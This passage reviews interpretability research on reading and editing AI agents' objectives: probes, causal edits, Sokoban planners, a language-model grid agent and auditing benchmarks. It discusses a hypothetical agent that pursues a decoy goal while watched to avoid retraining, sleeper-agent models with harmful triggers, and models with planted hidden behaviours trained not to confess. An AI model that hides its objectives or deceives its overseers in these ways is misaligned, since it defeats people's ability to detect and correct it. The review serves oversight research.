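The network may not be using the target's position even when a probe finds it easily. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that activations can contain information left over from earlier processing that later layers never read. Colognese and Jose's definition of an objective requires the action-selection mechanism to use the target information, but their probes tested only whether that information was present. They called probes blunt instruments that might pick up spurious correlations.

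In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks to check how much of a score is due to the probe itself. In a control task, researchers train the same kind of probe on arbitrary labels. If it does nearly as well on these, its success on the real labels is weak evidence about the network. Colognese and Jose's untrained network serves a similar purpose, but it controls for the architecture rather than for the probe's ability to memorise.

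A more direct test is to change the information and see whether the network behaves differently. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) recounts how Elazar and colleagues did this in 2021 with "amnesic probing", removing the information that a probe had found and measuring the effect on the model's performance. The probe's performance did not reliably indicate how much the model needed the information. Canby and colleagues argued in 2025 that the removal must be complete, so that the model can't recover the information from elsewhere, and selective, so that it doesn't damage anything else.

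Relying on probe scores can lead an overseer to look in the wrong layer of a network. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) swapped activations between images to study image-processing networks that count objects. In the final layer, probes could easily read the count from the parts of the representation that corresponded to the objects, but swapping those parts no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, swapping the corresponding parts changed the answer, although probes could recover little about the count from them.

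Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, found one reason why an accurate probe may latch on to something the network doesn't use. They analysed ridge regression, which fits a linear probe while penalising large weights. For each independent direction of variation in the activations, the probe's weight is

w = cov / (σ² + λ/n)

where cov is the direction's covariance with the target, σ² its variance, λ the strength of the penalty and n the number of examples. Suppose the network uses a direction with covariance 0.5 and variance 1, and ignores another with covariance 0.001 and variance 0.0001. Without a penalty, the weights are 0.5 and 10, so the probe points almost entirely in the direction that the network ignores. If λ/n is 0.01, the weights become about 0.50 and 0.10.

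They tested this on a small transformer that tracks the probabilities of three hidden states. The unpenalised probe predicted these probabilities with about a fortieth of the penalised probe's squared error. But when they edited the activations along the directions each probe had found, the error in the network's output was about 110 times larger with the unpenalised probe. They also probed Llama-2-7B, a language model, for people's birth years and tried to shift the decade that the model predicted. The error was 13.7 with the unpenalised probe, the same as with no edit, and 7.1 with the best penalised probe. This was fairly close to the 6.4 reached by a method that searched directly for the most effective edit. The edits became less effective when the penalty was too strong.

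Emneby and colleagues measured accuracy on the same data they used to fit the probes. This could inflate the unpenalised probe's accuracy on Llama, but not on the small transformer, where the data included every possible sequence up to the maximum length. Colognese and Jose claimed that one advantage of probes was that they could automatically extract the structures to edit, so these results matter for their plan. If their full-image probes had no penalty, the directions those probes found could be useless for steering the mouse, however accurate the probes were.

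Mini and colleagues edited the cheese channels in the n = 5 network and found causal evidence that they affect the mouse's choices. Colognese and Jose ran no such test on the cheese model. A mouse that reliably finds the cheese probably uses the cheese's position somewhere in its network, but their probes don't show which of the layers containing this information affect its choices.

### Probing a deceptive agent

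Colognese also considered a probe that would not need a list of candidate targets. The overseer would train it on the agent's internals to predict the outcome the agent brings about. The overseer could then study the probe to find the information it relied on, which would be a good candidate for the agent's objective.

He pointed out that this fails if the agent is already deceptive when the overseer collects the data. For example, a mouse that wants the gem might go to the cheese while someone is watching, so that nobody retrains it. Reaching the cheese is then an instrumental objective, which the mouse pursues for the sake of another goal. Because the mouse uses the cheese's position to choose its moves, even a probe that passed every causal test would point to the cheese and would not reveal that the mouse will later go for the gem.

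Colognese's partial answer was to watch for the agent switching objectives. If the agent uses the same action-selection mechanism for both objectives, its target information should change when it starts pursuing the gem, and the overseer could shut it down if the change is large. The overseer would get this warning only once the agent had begun to switch.

Other researchers have trained probes to detect the deception itself. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* studied language models trained to behave well until a trigger appeared, and then to do something harmful, such as writing insecure code. The team made probes from simple pairs of examples, such as a model answering "yes" or "no" when asked whether it was doing something dangerous. These probes performed well across several models, triggers and harmful behaviours, because the models' activations clearly showed whether a prompt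 would set off the harmful behaviour. Anthropic left open whether this would hold for a model that became deceptive without anyone training it to.

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues trained the probes in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* on examples from a model instructed to be honest or deceptive, and on responses to simple role-playing scenarios. They then tested the probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct in more realistic settings. Training these probes requires examples of deception that researchers can produce and label, and a model that conceals its objective for its own reasons may not resemble those examples. Even with a reliable deception probe, the overseer would know to distrust the cheese reading but would not know that the mouse was after the gem.

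## Agents that plan, and tests with a known objective

The maze network's cheese channels show where the cheese is, but not how much it matters. An agent that compares plans must have some way to rank them, which gives an overseer something more specific to look for. Colognese analyzed such an agent on paper, as he had the thermostat.

### A planner on paper

The agent sees a maze containing a mouse, a yellow star and a red gem, and its target is for the mouse to reach the star. A plan is a sequence of moves up to some maximum length. A world model predicts the state each plan would end in, a value function scores each predicted state, and the agent carries out the plan whose predicted state scores highest.

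If the mouse is at (mₓ, m_y) and the star at (sₓ, s_y), the score is minus the horizontal plus vertical distance between them:

V = −(|mₓ − sₓ| + |m_y − s_y|)

The function also receives the gem's position (gₓ, g_y) but doesn't use it. The highest possible score is 0, when the mouse is on the star. Walls don't affect the score, which isn't a problem if the agent considers plans long enough to reach the star. If all its plans are too short, it may pick one that ends in a dead end next to the star.

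Suppose the mouse starts at (1, 1), the star is at (3, 2), the gem is at (1, 3), and no walls are in the way. The table shows the scores of three plans under the original function and after two edits to its weights.

| Plan | Mouse ends at | Original score | Mouse and gem weights swapped | Star and gem weights swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, right, up | (3, 2) | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Up, up | (1, 3) | −3 | −3 | 0 |
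| Right, right | (3, 1) | −1 | −3 | −4 |

With the original function, the first plan wins and the mouse reaches the star.

Colognese did not write out the network for this function, but four ReLU units are enough, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x):

h₁ = ReLU(mₓ − sₓ), h₂ = ReLU(sₓ − mₓ)

h₃ = ReLU(m_y − s_y), h₄ = ReLU(s_y − m_y)

V = −(h₁ + h₂ + h₃ + h₄)

Every weight is 1, −1 or 0, and there are no biases, so no parameter corresponds to the 20 stored in the thermostat. The weight of −1 on the star's coordinate in h₁ matters only because the mouse's coordinate enters the same unit with a weight of 1, so the target is a property of the function as a whole.

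An overseer could still recover the objective by experiment. With the star held at (3, 2), the score is highest when the mouse is also at (3, 2). If the overseer moves the star, the best position for the mouse moves with it, while moving the gem changes nothing. To run this experiment, the overseer would have to find the value function inside a larger network, recognise that its output is a score, and control its inputs. Colognese expected finding and recognising the value function to be the hardest part.

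He also proposed sending the mouse to the gem instead by swapping the weights for the mouse's position with those for the gem's. This doesn't work because the edited function measures the distance from the gem to the star, which no plan changes, so every plan gets the same score. Swapping the star's weights with the gem's does send the mouse to the gem. He is still right that an edit to the value function can change what the agent pursues while leaving its world model intact.

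Scoring every plan becomes impractical as plans get longer. With four possible moves at each step, there are about 1.4 million plans of up to ten moves. A trained network would need a method that takes less computation, and that method might not include a separate value function.

### Plans inside Sokoban agents

The best-studied examples play Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the agent pushes four boxes onto four target squares. The agent can't pull boxes, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. In 2019, researchers at DeepMind introduced DRC, a network for such games that has several layers with memory and can run them several times before each move. It learns by trial and error, without a built-in world model or search procedure, yet it solves more levels when it gets extra time to compute before its first move.

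In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) tested whether this network plans. They trained linear probes to predict, for each square of the board, the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Either answer could also be "never". Each probe was given only the 32 activations of one layer at that square, but scored far better than a probe given the board itself.

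The predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets when drawn on the board. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and the agent sometimes abandoned a blocked route for a longer one. The predictions also became more accurate when the agent had extra time, as expected if it were improving a plan.

Bush and colleagues then edited the agent's plans. They built levels with a short route and a long route, and added the probe's vector for "never" to the activations at squares on the short route. They also added a vector for the first step of the long route. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent solved the level by the long route.

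| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random probe | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random probe | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The trained probes clearly found information that the agent uses. The levels varied little, since each set of 200 consisted of 25 designs in eight orientations. More importantly for objective detection, a successful edit still ended with every box on a target, so the edits changed how the agent reached its goal but not the goal itself.

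In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) ran similar tests on difficult standard levels, using a copy of the network they had trained themselves. They scored probes by F1, which is high only if a probe finds most of the true cases and raises few false alarms. They also measured how often an edit changed the agent's action as intended. The "best case" column counts an edit as successful if it could produce at least one alternative move that did not obviously trap a box.

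| What the probe predicts | F1 | Successful edits, average | Successful edits, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box the agent will move next | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target it will fill next | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The box probe predicted over 90 per cent of box movements 50 steps ahead. The target probe, which comes closest to reading what the agent is trying to achieve, had the lowest score and the least effect. When the team stopped forcing a bad plan on the agent, the agent usually worked out a better one and followed it, so the edits had not removed whatever makes one plan better than another for this agent.

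### Is there a value function?

Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a member of the team, had hoped to find this. In a talk early in the project, *Understanding Planning in Neural Networks*, he hypothesised that the network holds several candidate plans and evaluations of how good they are, and that probes could detect these evaluations.

The network has an output that estimates its future reward, which it uses only in training. A probe that read a whole layer predicted this estimate almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.977 or more. But Taufeeque and colleagues suspected that the probe was counting the squares the agent was going to cross. The agent loses 0.1 points per step, so the length of the plan almost determines the remaining reward. Such a probe would detect a consequence of the plan rather than the criterion that selected it. Probes that read one square at a time did worse, with an R² between 0.41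 and 0.79, and the team saw no sign of separate values for separate plans. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not generate several plans and choose the one with the highest predicted value.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion in a follow-up, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. They inspected all 96 channels of the same network and found that 59 of them store planned movements directly. High activation at a square in a "box right" channel, for example, means that the agent will push a box right from there. Erasing what these path channels had stored from the previous step cut the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37 channels. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still cut it by 41.3 per cent, so the larger number of path channels doesn't fully explain the difference.

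Editing these channels also controlled the agent's own movement better than editing along the probe's directions, with a success rate of 53.2 per cent compared with 20.7 per cent. For box movement the gain was small, from 82.5 to 86.3 per cent, and within the margin of error. The team attributed the difference to the probes also giving weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan.

They could then trace how the network builds a plan:

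1. Connections from the input activate path channels next to boxes and targets.
2. Other connections extend these path segments square by square, forward from boxes and backward from targets.
3. Obstacles produce negative activations, which spread back along a path and remove it.
4. Where two directions compete at a square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

In a level with two equally good routes, the slightly stronger one soon displaced the other. When the team cut the connections between the competing channels, both routes stayed active.

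Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the path activations amount to a learned value function, because they spread information about whether a path is good or bad along its length and determine which direction is selected. They also call the network a mesa-optimiser, a trained system that pursues a goal through internal reasoning. But they acknowledge that the activations don't reflect the cost of each step. The agent tends to take shorter paths because the activations spreading from the two ends meet sooner, and the team used this to make it take the longer of two paths.

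The two studies disagree less than they appear to, because they looked for different things. The 2024 study looked for a score attached to a whole plan, while the later one found activations that rank possible moves at each square. Neither found anything like the value function of Colognese's planner, which an overseer could isolate and evaluate on imaginary states. In the Sokoban network, the information that boxes belong on targets seems to lie partly in the connections that start backward paths at target squares. One way to test this would be to start those paths from another kind of square and see whether the agent takes the boxes there.

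Researchers have also trained transformers, the architecture behind most language models, to solve mazes and then probed them. Ivanitskiy and colleagues found linearly structured representations of the maze in these models, but Taufeeque and colleagues point out that such work often identifies how a network represents its situation rather than its plan.

### A language model in a grid

Researchers can also use a language model as a toy agent by stating a goal in its prompt. The Project Telos team did this with OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026). They gave the model a text map of a grid and asked it to reach a goal square one move at a time.

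The model made the best possible move 97.3 per cent of the time on 7×7 grids and 78.7 per cent on 15×15 grids. It always succeeded when it needed a key to open a door on the way. When the team removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves were towards it. The team suspects that the model associates keys with progress in games. This is a small example of an agent that almost always does what its overseers asked but is also influenced by something else.

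The team then used probes to reconstruct the map from the model's activations. A probe with a hidden layer identified 75.7 per cent of squares correctly on 11×11 grids, compared with 39.1 per cent for a linear probe. The better probe usually placed the goal within two squares of its true position. It had no category for keys, so it can't explain why the model was drawn to them.

On average, 82.5 per cent of the model's moves were optimal on the reconstructed map. Of the moves that were not optimal on the real grid, 57.9 per cent were optimal on the reconstruction. Arghal and colleagues take this as evidence that many mistakes come from an imprecise picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. However, the model's moves fitted the real grid better than the reconstruction in most conditions. On open ground two of the four moves are often optimal, so even a faulty map will agree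 with many moves by chance.

Probes could also recover part of the plan. They predicted the model's next move correctly 41.5 per cent of the time before it wrote out its reasoning and 66.5 per cent afterwards. They got all of the first five moves right in at most 7.3 per cent of cases, which is low but far above the 0.1 per cent expected from guessing. The accuracy of the reconstructed map fell from about 75 per cent before the reasoning to about 60 per cent after it. An overseer would therefore do better to probe for the goal's location before the reasoning and for the next move after it.

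The causal evidence is much weaker than in Sokoban. Editing a single layer at the positions where the probes had decoded the map did not change the model's behaviour. Edits worked only when the team applied them to every layer at once, either at the grid text or just before the model's answer.

### Checking a method against a known answer

In all these studies, the researchers already knew what the agent was supposed to do. A detection method also needs to work for people who don't know. Colognese proposes the auditing game as a benchmark for this. A blue team claims to have a method, such as one for reading an agent's objective from its internals. A red team builds models to test it, and a judge checks that the blue team uses that method. If the blue team passes, the red team designs a harder test.

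In one version, the red team trains several maze agents, each to reach a different object, and the blue team must say which agent pursues which object. The judge is there to stop the blue team from just watching where each agent goes. A harder version uses two chess networks, one trained to capture the king and the other the queen. These objectives are correlated, so the networks would be harder to tell apart by their behaviour. The blue team might also have to redirect a maze agent to an object the red team chooses.

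Colognese saw that the red team in such a test has to know its own models' objectives, but the tools that could confirm them are the ones being tested. Knowing what a model was trained for is not enough, because it may have learned a different objective, as the corner-seeking mouse did. A blue team that correctly identified "corner" as its network's objective would fail the test if the red team had recorded "cheese" as the answer.

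Garriga-Alonso proposed to avoid this by embedding known rewards in toy models and checking whether probes find them. The correct answer is then known, but the models may be too simple. It was very easy to find how his first toy models planned, and he came to think they were unrealistic. He planned to try the probes on more realistic networks, such as the Sokoban agent, and use the results to build better toy models. Colognese's planner could be one of these, since its value function is known exactly.

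In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues brought the auditing game to language models by having teams search a model for a planted objective. A larger successor, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), replaces the teams with an AI investigator. It contains 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or secretly favouring a particular country. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on example conversations or documents describing the behaviour. They then trained the models not to confess, also in two ways.

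The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with each model and use one additional tool. It then made ten guesses about the planted behaviour, and succeeded if another language model judged that any of them matched. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the investigator 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

With chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0 per cent without using the target model's internals. The tool had a second language model write many varied openings, which the target continued as plain text instead of answering as an assistant.

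Tools that read or edited activations helped less, and only on some models. On models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, they raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On models trained on conversations and given the same training against confession, the rate rose only from 33.5 to 34.4 per cent. One tool, which pushed the model's activations towards honesty, lowered the overall rate to 22.3 per cent.

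These figures measure how well one investigator used each tool, not how much information the tool revealed. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the investigator failed to use good evidence from some tools because it rarely called them, could not separate the evidence from noise, or did not turn the evidence into the right guess. An expert might do better with the same output.

AuditBench also only partly solves the answer-key problem. The team confirmed that every model showed its planted behaviour more strongly than the original Llama did, but a model can flatter users without having an internal criterion that favours flattery. A method could therefore score well on AuditBench even if it can't detect an objective in Colognese's sense.
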